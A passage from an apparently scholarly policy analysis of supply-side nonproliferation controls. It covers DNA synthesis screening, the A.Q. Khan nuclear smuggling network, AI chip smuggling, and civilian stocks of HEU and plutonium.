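Companies in North America, Europe and China make most of the DNA that laboratories order. They include Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies in the United States, GenScript, which has its main operations in Nanjing, and many smaller firms. No official register lists them all. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have long put their share of world capacity at about 80%. Capacity is the wrong measure, however, because a buyer looking for a careless seller can go to the firms outside the consortium.

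Membership does not guarantee effective screening either. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 38 providers with disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them. That makes r, as used above for pump makers, about 5%, and at that rate the number of sellers hardly matters. Companies have updated their software since then, but nobody has published a comparable test showing how much the rate has improved.

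A company that screens pays for software and for staff to examine doubtful orders, and it delays some customers. One that doesn't is cheaper and quicker. Nuclear suppliers faced the same undercutting, and their governments solved it by making the conditions common. For DNA, most governments have so far left this to the companies:

| Place | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|
| United States | A condition of federal research money under the 2024 framework, which the president ordered officials to replace in 2025; no general duty on sellers |
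| European Union | The Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would oblige sellers to screen; it binds nobody until Parliament and member states adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024, which companies may follow or not |
| China | The Biosecurity Law of 2021 makes buyers register listed biological agents and equipment; it does not tell DNA companies to screen orders |

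The United States attaches conditions to research grants, but these conditions govern the buyers least likely to cause harm, because somebody planning an attack would not be spending a federal grant. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department write binding rules.

One set of common rules does have legal force. The Australia Group, an export control body of 42 countries and the European Union, lists dangerous pathogens and their genetic elements, and its members require licences to export them. China and Russia are not members. Only exports need a licence, so the rules don't cover orders from a company in the customer's own country.

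## Dealing with a breach: the A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta, committed the worst known breach of the supplier rules. He stole centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s and bought equipment for Pakistan's bomb programme through foreign dealers. From the late 1980s he used many of the same dealers to sell to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, called this the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever, but Montgomery argues that the sales slowed the buyers down and exposed their programmes.

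### From a Dutch laboratory to Kahuta

Western governments saw centrifuges as a risk long before Khan. In 1960 and 1961 Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United States agreed to keep new centrifuge research secret. John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would work but thought it "worth trying", according to Burr (2015). The secrecy lasted about fifteen years.

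The three European countries combined their centrifuge work in 1970 and founded Urenco the next year. Khan reached Urenco's secrets through FDO, an engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor to its Dutch partner. In 1974 he got access to classified design documents. A veteran quoted in Nuclear Engineering International said the Dutch partner gave Khan a lot of data on a new German machine because it was "in a hurry" to set it up. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975.

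He also took a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*. Pakistani industry could not make much of what the designs required, so Khan could use the list to find suppliers. He bought machinery in Europe and materials in Africa, and sent shipments and payments through the United Arab Emirates. Many sellers must have guessed the purpose. Khan said later that they "literally begged us to buy their equipment".

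American agencies were reading faxes and telexes from some of these firms. The United States sent Turkey dozens of protests about electrical parts going to Pakistan, and Turkish officials replied that their export laws gave them no power to interfere. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the nuclear imports, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration pushed through a $3.2 billion aid package with a six-year waiver of the nuclear sanctions. According to a former deputy director of the CIA, Pakistan had the bomb by 1987.

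By then Khan had old centrifuges to sell, because Pakistan was replacing its first model, the P-1, with a better one, the P-2. His laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges and handed out brochures at arms fairs.

### What the buyers received

Iran, the first buyer, received drawings of the P-1 centrifuge and parts of two dismantled machines in 1987. It told the IAEA that it put only three researchers on the project for the next six years.

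The second delivery came between 1994 and 1996. BSA Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory, told Malaysian police that he had arranged the shipping of two containers of used centrifuges. According to Tahir's account, published by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. Libya had ordered most of the goods in 1991, but a UN embargo the next year left them in storage in Dubai, and the network sold them to Iran instead. The parts were of poor quality, and to make up for this the network gave Iran a full set of P-2 drawings in 1996.

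Libya turned Khan down in 1984, when an official judged that enrichment was beyond the country's scientists and factories. It bought information about the P-1 centrifuge in 1991, but Crail reported in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that Libya decided the information was not worth the price. It still went back to Khan, and in 1997 it received 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more. It then ordered 10,000 P-2s. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) calculated in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that this order amounted to about a million components, and that the finished plant could have produced roughly 50,000 SWU a year. That is enough for about nine significant quantities of HEU.

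Pakistan could not supply as much as Libya had ordered, so the network set up production elsewhere. In Shah Alam, Malaysia, a precision-engineering company with about 30 staff made 14 types of component under a contract worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time. The staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, collected the drawings after each job and erased them from the computers. Police in South Africa later found a steel piping system for 1,000 centrifuges in 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The IAEA found that companies or dealers from 13 countries had some part in the Libyan order.

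| Buyer | What it received | What it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings of the P-1 and P-2, parts for about 500 P-1 machines | About $3 million for the delivery of 1994–96 |
| Libya | 20 complete P-1s, two P-2s, many P-2 parts but none of the rotating ones, machine tools, about two tonnes of uranium gas, and most of the drawings for a bomb | About $100 million, according to press reports |
| North Korea | Centrifuge designs, a few assembled machines and a shopping list for thousands more | Probably missiles |

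The North Korean case is the least understood. Pakistan bought North Korean missiles for cash until it ran short of foreign currency around 1996. American analysts believe the two countries then agreed to swap Pakistani centrifuges for North Korean missiles.

Other governments declined the network's offers. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary offered Iraq enrichment equipment and a bomb design in Khan's name. Iraqi scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began before they received one.

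### How governments broke it up

By April 2000 British intelligence officials had linked Khan to enrichment equipment going to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. They and their American colleagues waited three and a half years to act because they wanted to learn who else was buying and who was supplying. During that time the network opened the Malaysian workshop and began shipping P-2 parts to Libya in bulk.

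In October 2003 the German and Italian authorities helped them divert a German-registered ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto. Agents removed five containers of Malaysian parts they had tracked from the factory, including casings for 2,208 centrifuges, about a fifth of the Libyan order. But Tahir told the police that the ship also carried Turkish-made equipment that got through to Libya, and that a shipment of electrical gear followed two weeks later.

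On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes. The seizure was not the only reason, because Libya had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March. Inspectors who arrived in January found the P-2 parts and machine tools still in their boxes, and the United States had shipped the equipment out by March 2004.

The Americans then told Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that they would soon reveal what they knew. On 4 February 2004 Khan apologised on television. He described his activities as "errors of judgment" made in good faith, according to *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004). Musharraf pardoned him. Pakistan kept him under house arrest until 2009 but never let foreign investigators question him in person. He died in 2021.

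Whether Pakistan's government approved the sales is still disputed. Khan said publicly that he had acted alone. But according to journalists briefed by a Pakistani general, Khan had told investigators that army chiefs approved the deals with Iran and North Korea. Dawn reported that Clary concluded in his thesis that Khan acted largely independently, because the state had too much to lose and the money went to Khan and his associates. A report discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that Khan sometimes acted with the state and sometimes without it, and that Pakistani leaders should have known. If that is right, export rules alone could not have stopped him, since the NPT puts no duties on a state that never joined it.

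Few of the others went to prison for long.

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BSA Tahir | Organised sales and shipping from Dubai | Malaysia detained him for four years without trial and released him in 2008 |
| Gotthard Lerch, German engineer | Arranged equipment for Libya | A German court gave him five and a half years in 2008, and he went free because of time already served |
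| Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, Swiss engineers | Supplied parts and ran the Malaysian production | A Swiss court gave them two to just over four years in 2012, and none returned to prison |
| Gerhard Wisser, businessman in South Africa | Organised the piping system | A South African court gave him a suspended sentence and three years' house arrest in 2007 |

The leads ran to some 30 countries, according to American RadioWorks, and no international court could try the smugglers, so each country had to bring its own cases with evidence held by others. In the Swiss case, Urs Tinner said he had been informing the CIA, and the government destroyed many of the files before the trial, which made prosecution harder. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) found that very few members had been successfully prosecuted. That is a weak deterrent for people whose main motive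 was greed, according to *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006).

### Where the controls failed

Khan's breach happened at a contractor, and a similar one followed in Germany. Before the 1991 Gulf War, at least two experts from MAN, a German firm that worked with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints for an early centrifuge and nearly all the drawings for a much more advanced one. The Dutch had tightened their security after Khan, but Germany had not learned from his case. Urenco did not severely limit what contractors could see until inspectors found the drawings in Iraq.

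The control lists failed because the network sold parts. A complete centrifuge is clearly a controlled item, but a P-2 centrifuge has roughly 100 parts, and many resemble ordinary industrial goods. The Malaysian factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not subject to export controls, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. After the seizure, Malaysian nuclear officials studied photographs of the finished parts and could not be certain they were for a centrifuge, so even a careful manufacturer in Shah Alam would have seen almost nothing suspicious.

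Several governments did not police their own companies. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so firms there could buy from other members with hardly any check on how the goods would be used. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the group. Most of the goods for Libya passed through Dubai's free trade zone, some of them more than once.

There had been plenty of warnings. In 1995 UN inspectors found the Iraqi record of Khan's offer and asked Pakistan about it, but Pakistan denied everything. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions matched a Pakistani design. In February 2003 inspectors at Natanz recognised a Dutch centrifuge with distinctive changes. The warnings were useful partly because the customers had bought versions of the same machines, so what investigators learned about one programme helped them understand the next.

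### Whether the network helped its customers

Montgomery treats the network as the case where spreading nuclear technology should have worked best. Khan had stolen plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they omitted the reasons for the designers' choices of materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge and dropped it for Khan's. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simple home-grown centrifuges.

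The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the Pakistani machine, which took six years, was more complicated and did more work than the ones that took two. Countries that designed their own centrifuges also tended to have the engineers to do it, so Pakistan, with its weaker industry, might have needed more than two years even for a simple one.

Libya's case best supports Montgomery's argument. Libya worked on the project for nearly twenty years after its first meeting with Khan, but never assembled a complete cascade or used its bomb drawings. Albright and Hinderstein thought that the plant could have been producing HEU by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network, but the network had delivered none of the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make.

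Iran's case is less clear. The country received its first drawings in 1987 and did not feed uranium gas into a centrifuge until 1999. It had three researchers on the job and would have been slow with any design, so Khan cannot be to blame for all twelve years. In November 2007 the IAEA found 2,952 machines running at Natanz on less gas than they were designed to take. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the P-1 helped whoever wrote Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges there around 2010. Still, by 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, mostly P-1s, and many of its later models descend from the P-2 drawings that the network had handed over as compensation. Machines of both kinds produced the stock of 60% enriched uranium that inspectors lost track of in June 2025.

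Albright and Hinderstein judged that Iran and Libya would have been severely hindered without Khan, because the drawings let them skip difficult research. Burr notes that experts disagree over whether Iran gained a meaningful head start. The dates of Iran's program cannot settle the question alone, because we don't know how quickly Iran would have progressed without Khan's help.

North Korea fits Montgomery's argument worst, and he treats it as the harder case. The country chose the better P-2 centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring forward the first bomb. But the reactor that made the plutonium can produce only about 6 kg a year, less than one significant quantity, while outside estimates put the output of North Korea's centrifuge plants at 11 to 14 significant quantities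 of HEU a year. The network helped North Korea build a larger arsenal, and this effect came long after governments had closed the network down.

Montgomery's description of the outcome as a non-proliferation success is therefore right for Libya but too generous for the other two. The harm depended on whether governments stepped in before the buyer could make its own parts. After that, seizing a ship or arresting a dealer no longer made any difference. The designs cannot be taken back. The IAEA found that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in computer files, which are easy to copy and pass on.

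### Repairs since 2004

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those outside the suppliers' groups, to make it a crime to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to run effective export controls. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, the two main gaps in the Libyan supply chain, passed export control laws in 2007 and 2010. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the Council at least one report on what they have done to comply. Enforcement is much harder than reporting, and many states lack trained customs officers.

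The Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all rule for unlisted goods, also from 2004, would probably have missed the Malaysian aluminium, since neither Singapore nor Malaysia was a member and nobody involved in the sale was suspicious. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted a binding treaty on exports, but governments did not take up the idea.

They also agreed to stop more ships. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush launched in May 2003, has the support of over 100 states but no headquarters or budget of its own. Albright and Hinderstein credited it with the BBC China seizure, but John Wolf, a senior State Department official at the time, later said the operation was separate. The agents on that ship found what they had been told about but missed the Turkish parts, which shows how much interdiction depends on good intelligence.

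No second private network offering a whole enrichment plant has come to light in more than twenty years. That is encouraging, but Khan sold to Iran for about fifteen years before inspectors saw the results, so a successor that started after 2011 could still be hidden. Resolution 1540 also did little about sales by governments. North Korea went on helping Syria build the Al Kibar reactor until Israel bombed it, more than three years after the resolution passed.

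Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, judged that illegal nuclear trade was getting worse, because more developing countries could make high-quality parts and few of them controlled exports. They thought Turkey and Saudi Arabia had a medium probability of seeking nuclear weapons or the means to make them through illegal trade within five to ten years, and Egypt a low to medium one. The ten years ended in 2023, and there is no public evidence that any of the three did so. The forecast may have been too gloomy, like many in this field, or better controls may have helped prevent it from coming true.

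One piece of evidence favours the controls, although it predates the repairs. In 2002 and 2003 an Iranian contractor working on the P-2 obtained 150 special magnets and then tried to buy tens of thousands. The suppliers cancelled the orders. A development project needs only small purchases, but a production plant has to place large orders, which are easier to notice.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smugglers operate in some of the same places as Khan did, including Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates, and like Khan they sell through front companies in third countries with false paperwork. They move far more goods than he did. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is 70%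 of the 200,000 AI chips that an American official thought Huawei could make in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months.

Prosecutors have begun to catch up:

| Date | Place | Case |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Fraud charges against three men over servers worth about $390 million |
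| August 2025 | California | Charges against two people over chips worth tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Florida | Charges against four people, who allegedly got 400 older Nvidia chips into China |
| December 2025 | Texas | A company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of chips |
| March 2026 | New York | Charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over sales worth $2.5 billion |

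In the New York case, prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought the servers, that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the defendants set up dummy servers to satisfy auditors. At about $35,000 for a chip and its share of the server, $510 million would buy nearly 15,000 chips. A single scheme of that size makes the estimate of 140,000 chips for a whole year look reasonable. Because dummies can pass a count, auditors also need to test a sample of the servers, as inspectors do with cans of plutonium.

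Enforcement is thin for a trade this large. Grunewald and Fist noted that the American agency in charge had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia. But legal action has been quicker than in the nuclear case. Prosecutors brought these five cases within about three and a half years of the first controls, whereas Khan's first theft led to one conviction, by a Dutch court in his absence in 1983. Judges overturned it on appeal because he had not properly received the summons.

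Khan's customers had to turn bad drawings and worn parts into working machines, and most of them struggled. A buyer of a smuggled chip gets a finished product with public instructions and can use it within days, so Montgomery's argument is not reassuring about chips. If all 140,000 chips were as fast as an H100 and worked in one place at a third of their top speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 25 days. In practice, they arrive in small lots and end up with many owners, so they are less useful for one huge training run but still good for running models.

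On the other hand, the damage from a chip breach fades somewhat with time. Chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, so a buyer who depends on smuggling has to keep smuggling, which gives investigators more chances to catch someone. By contrast, a centrifuge design stolen in 1974 was still the basis of new plants half a century later. Stolen model weights fall somewhere in between, because copies last forever but better models soon make them less valuable.

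### Test orders for DNA

The evidence on whether DNA companies refuse dangerous orders comes from surveys and tests. Of the 12 DNA companies that replied to a 2005 survey by the magazine *New Scientist*, five said they screened every order, four said they screened some and three said they screened none. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, altered piece of smallpox DNA, and a company delivered it to a home address in London.

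The influenza test that Edison, Toner and Esvelt ran in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, was much larger. Two of the 38 providers refused the order. If those providers are treated as a sample of the market, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate between about 1% and 18%. The test covered one kind of order from one group of buyers, and companies might have refused a plainer request more often. Still, even a refusal rate of 18% is far too low for a control that a single careless seller can defeat.

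No law obliged the other 36 companies to refuse, so there was nobody to prosecute, and the repair was left to the companies and their software suppliers. A published retest would show whether it worked, within limits. If another 38 sellers all refused, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with about one careless seller in every thirteen:

1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 0.076

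## Reducing legitimate demand: highly enriched uranium and the plutonium exception

Inspectors, licensing officials and police have less to guard when fewer people need bomb material for civilian work. The United States began helping reactor operators give up highly enriched uranium in 1978, and civilian use has since fallen greatly. Governments never achieved a similar reduction for plutonium, and the civilian stock is still growing.

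IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them. Most of the rest is fuel for naval and research reactors, or surplus waiting to be diluted. States without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes of HEU. By contrast, only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium is in weapons or available for them. The other 430 tonnes is either civilian or former military material that its owners have promised not to use in weapons.

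### Getting HEU out of laboratories and hospitals

American officials recognised early that research reactors could spread bomb material. In 1954, as the United States began exporting them under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the Atomic Energy Commission considered how highly enriched the fuel could safely be. Operators wanted highly enriched fuel because it allows a more compact core, which gives experimenters more neutrons. Lawrence Hafstad, a senior official, recommended exporting nothing above 20% enrichment, and the first exports stayed within that limit. The United States and the Soviet Union then began using research reactors to win allies. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), they sent reactors that ran on weapon-grade uranium to about forty states without nuclear weapons.

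India's test in 1974 led the United States to revive the 20% limit for new exports, but the old reactors were still running. Converting one is harder than it sounds. Weapon-grade fuel is about 93% uranium-235 and its replacement is 19.75%, so a core of the same size has to hold nearly five times as much uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235:

93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7

The old fuel plates could not hold that much, so engineers had to develop denser fuels. The last two cores at Kyoto University's test reactor needed a new alloy of uranium and molybdenum. A South Korean institute turned it into powder, and a French company pressed and coated it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US energy department that runs the conversion programme, called the work a decade-long effort in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership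 with Japan* (2025).

By September 2025 the programme had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 research reactors and isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. This total slightly overstates the programme's effect because it includes reactors that closed from old age. The remaining reactors are the hardest to convert. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists five high-performance American reactors, along with others in Belgium, France and Germany, that cannot do their work on any low-enriched fuel regulators have approved so far.

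The other large civilian use of HEU was making medical isotopes. Technetium-99m, which American doctors use in more than 40,000 procedures a day, comes from molybdenum-99, which producers used to make by putting small pieces of HEU in a reactor. In 2012 governments promised to end the practice by 2015. South Africa's producer switched to LEU in 2017, the Dutch one in 2018 and the Belgian one in March 2023, eight years late, as NNSA (2023) reported. Australia's producer had always used LEU. American law helped by banning HEU exports for isotope production once officials certified that there was enough molybdenum-99 from LEU to supply American patients, which they did in December 2021. The industry had used 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year, or one to two significant quantities, and now uses none.

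Suppliers also took old fuel back. NTI's *Risky Business* (2026) counts 25 countries that have got rid of all their HEU or separated plutonium in the past two decades, and 24 that still have some. NNSA counted 28 countries plus Taiwan in 2015, when Uzbekistan sent its last HEU to Russia, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. The two lists probably cover different years and use different definitions. If Ukraine had not given up its HEU more than a decade ago, some of its research sites would have held bomb material during the Russian invasion.

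The pace has slowed. Nigeria returned just over a kilogram of highly enriched uranium to China in 2018, and no other country gave up the last of its stock until May 2026, when American, British and Venezuelan officials removed 13.5 kg from Venezuela. According to IPFM's *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026), the country's reactor shut in 1991. The United States took back the fuel it had supplied in 1998 and 1999, but the British fuel stayed for another 27 years. That fuel was enriched to barely above 20%, so it contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, a ninth of a significant quantity. For the 2027 budget year, the US energy department aims to deal with 15 kg of weapons-usable material abroad.

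These amounts are tiny next to 1,240 tonnes. The case for collecting them is that they were in the places easiest to rob, such as universities and half-abandoned laboratories, and that a country without HEU doesn't need to guard any.

The largest cut came from weapons. In 1993 Russia agreed to take 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads, dilute it to LEU and sell it to American power companies, and the last shipment arrived in 2013. Without that deal the world would have about 40% more HEU. Dilution works because the result is reactor fuel, which nobody can turn back into weapon-grade uranium without an enrichment plant. The deal also paid for itself, because American reactors needed the fuel anyway.

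### Submarines and breeder reactors

Navies have not joined the effort to reduce demand for HEU. American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which lets a reactor last for the boat's whole life without refuelling. When the United States declared 200 tonnes of HEU surplus to its weapons in 2005, it set aside 160 tonnes for ships and only 20 tonnes for dilution to LEU. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the naval reserve should last until the 2050s. NNSA then wants 1.2 million SWU a year of new capacity for naval fuel. That would make about six tonnes of HEU a year, at the 193 SWU per kilogram calculated earlier for 90% uranium.

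France fuels its submarines with LEU, though it has to refuel them every several years. The American navy has resisted switching to LEU for that reason. Its choice also affects states without nuclear weapons, because under a 2021 agreement Australia is to get submarines with weapon-grade fuel. Standard safeguards agreements let a government withdraw material from inspection while a submarine is using it. No state has yet done so, and the IAEA and Australia are still working out how to check fuel that inspectors cannot see.

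Russia has started a new trade in HEU as power-reactor fuel. China's two CFR-600 reactors are breeders, a type that can make more plutonium than it consumes, and Russia made the first core of one of them from HEU. A 2019 contract covers that fuel for seven years. Zhang cites an industry source who says that the second reactor, which probably started up in autumn 2026, also runs on Russian HEU. Both countries already have the bomb, and Russia's terms bar China from making weapons with what the reactors produce. Still, this is a large new civilian use of HEU, which other governments have spent almost fifty years taking out of civilian use. China has built its own fuel production lines, including one for plutonium, and these may eventually replace the Russian supply.

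### HALEU and the old quantity limit

The conversion programme relied on the 20% enrichment line, since it moved reactors to fuel just below it. Designers of new power reactors now want the same grade in far larger amounts. GAO reports that the energy department expects American demand of 50 tonnes a year by 2035 and 500 tonnes by 2050. Such forecasts deserve caution. In 2021 an industry group expected demand to total 125 tonnes by 2025, but most of the reactors are still only designs, and the department expects to have only about 21 tonnes to distribute by the end of 2028.

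Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), who proposed an enrichment ceiling of 10% to 12% in *Science*, argued that regulators had kept an old rule's limit on enrichment but forgotten its limit on quantity. In 1954 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised that uranium enriched to less than 10% was useless for a weapon in any quantity, but that between 10% and 20% the amount a country held mattered. Hafstad therefore paired the 20% limit with a cap on each country's total, which worked out at 100 kg for uranium at 10% and 31 kg at 20%. Officials later dropped the cap, and American security rules came to exempt any quantity below 20%, for reasons that are still classified.

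Kemp and colleagues offer two explanations. Research reactors used small fuel loads, and the industry panel that shaped the rules in the 1960s expected the world to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU look harmless by comparison. Neither reason holds now. Some planned reactors would each contain several tonnes of HALEU, about a hundred times the 1954 cap for a whole country. Besides the lower ceiling, they proposed that the weapons laboratories conduct a review and that independent experts check it. If richer fuel stayed in use, they wanted it guarded well enough to prevent theft, as HEU is. Present rules for HALEU aim only to detect a theft early.

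Two replies followed within three months. The American Nuclear Society (2024), the professional body for the industry's engineers, pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than sixty years without any sign of diversion. It objected to the United States changing an international threshold alone, and to proposing a review while announcing its result. But the sixty-year record comes from reactors with small amounts of fuel, so it does not address the main point.

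Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, made a better case. They thought the article exaggerated how easily anyone could build such a weapon. They also thought it selectively quoted the testimony it relied on, from the former Los Alamos official J. Carson Mark, who had also called the design penalties "quite tremendous". They showed that its claim of modest costs rested on a workshop about very small reactors. Under a 12% ceiling, some small high-temperature reactors would no longer be viable, and breeders and related designs would be impossible or need plutonium, which is worse. They still agreed that a review was reasonable.

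Nobody without secret clearance can settle whether a HALEU bomb is practical. Even if it isn't, a stock of HALEU is a problem in any country that has centrifuges, because over nine-tenths of the enrichment work for weapon-grade uranium is already done. This is a stronger reason to limit which countries receive HALEU, and to guard it better, than to lower the enrichment ceiling everywhere. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, wrote that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies (NNSA 2025). She left office that month with the change of administration. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman 2025) has since addressed the narrower question of how many kilograms should trigger the strictest protection.

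### How the civilian plutonium stock built up

IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* puts the civilian plutonium that governments reported for the end of 2024 at about 379 tonnes, or about 47,000 significant quantities. The total was five tonnes higher than a year earlier.

| Country | Tonnes stored there | Tonnes it owns |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 140.9 | 116.8 |
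| France | 113.7 | 99.3 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| United States | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 44.4 |

Only 146 tonnes are under IAEA or European safeguards, mainly the French and Japanese plutonium. The other 232 tonnes match the combined holdings of Britain, Russia and the United States. As nuclear-armed states, they do not have to open this plutonium to inspection and have only promised not to use it in weapons. The list also lacks recent figures for China, which last reported its civilian stock for the end of 2016, when it was 41 kg.

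The American stock is mostly surplus from weapons. The others accumulated because planners from the 1950s to the 1970s expected uranium to run short and breeder reactors to replace ordinary ones. Breeders need plutonium to start, so separating it from spent fuel in advance seemed sensible. Then prospectors found much more uranium than predicted, and breeders proved expensive and unreliable.

Reprocessing continued anyway. Britain reprocessed partly because the metal-clad fuel from its early reactors corroded in storage ponds, and partly because it had foreign customers. It closed its last reprocessing plant only in 2022. France mixes plutonium with uranium into MOX fuel for some of its ordinary reactors, but French plants separate plutonium faster than the reactors use it, and French-owned stocks grew by three tonnes in 2024. Japan has little uranium of its own and nowhere to bury spent fuel.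 It sent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing while it built its own plant, and about four-fifths of its plutonium is still in those two countries. Russia never gave up on breeder reactors and runs them partly on civilian plutonium.

### Whether power-reactor plutonium works in a bomb

Supporters of reprocessing have long argued that this plutonium is useless to a weapon-maker. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, so its plutonium builds up isotopes that make it hotter, more radioactive and less predictable than weapon-grade plutonium. If they are right, the 379 tonnes is mostly a storage problem.

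The American government disagrees. In 1962 it exploded a device using plutonium that it later called reactor-grade. Kemp and colleagues quote a 1997 energy department assessment that even a group using first-generation designs could get a reliable explosion from such material. The IAEA also makes no distinction by grade, and counts 8 kg of either kind as a significant quantity. Sceptics answer that the government has never published the isotopic mix of the 1962 material. Officials then called anything less pure than weapon-grade "reactor-grade", so the test may be weak evidence about fuel from a modern power station.

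The doubt about the test is fair, but the 1997 assessment does not depend on the test, and it came from a department that designs weapons. The sceptics have a stronger point when they say that no state has built an arsenal from this material. A government with a reactor can make better plutonium by taking the fuel out sooner, so power-reactor plutonium is a poor first choice for a state with time to plan. It would look more attractive to a government in a hurry that already had tonnes of it in store, or to thieves who could get nothing else. Cosgrove and Read accept that it works in a bomb, and say that governments tolerate the risk because removing it would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled power. That is true of the plutonium inside spent fuel, which every such reactor makes, but nobody has to separate that plutonium from the fuel.

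### Britain's plan to bury it and America's offer to sell

Plutonium is harder to dispose of than HEU. Diluting HEU with uranium-238 makes it safe, but plutonium has no common isotope that does the same, and anything else mixed with it can in principle be removed chemically. Burning plutonium as MOX costs more than buying ordinary fuel, so an owner has to pay to dispose of it, while Russia could sell its diluted HEU.

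In January 2025 Britain decided to pay to dispose of its plutonium. It had leaned towards MOX in 2011, but under the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) it plans to lock the plutonium into a solid waste form and eventually bury it deep underground. Officials thought this would put it "beyond reach" soonest. When a minister was asked in Parliament why Britain would not use the plutonium for energy, he or she replied that all the country's current and planned reactors use uranium fuel (Parallel Parliament's *Sellafield* (2025)). Sellafield has already treated a little of the most troublesome material, but the main building work will not start until about 2030, and the whole job will take decades.

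The United States has gone the other way. It had been mixing surplus plutonium with a material that makes it hard to separate chemically, then sending the mixture for burial, and had begun doing the same with small stocks from abroad. It recently finished treating about 20 kg from Switzerland, one of six countries that have sent their plutonium to South Carolina. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to the main programme, except where the government has legal obligations to South Carolina. The energy department now offers 19.7 tonnes to industry and wants to reclassify other surplus plutonium as vital to defence. In May 2026 it opened negotiations with five companies, including Oklo, a start-up whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Department of Energy (2026) calls the plan a way to turn a costly waste problem into "a national energy asset".

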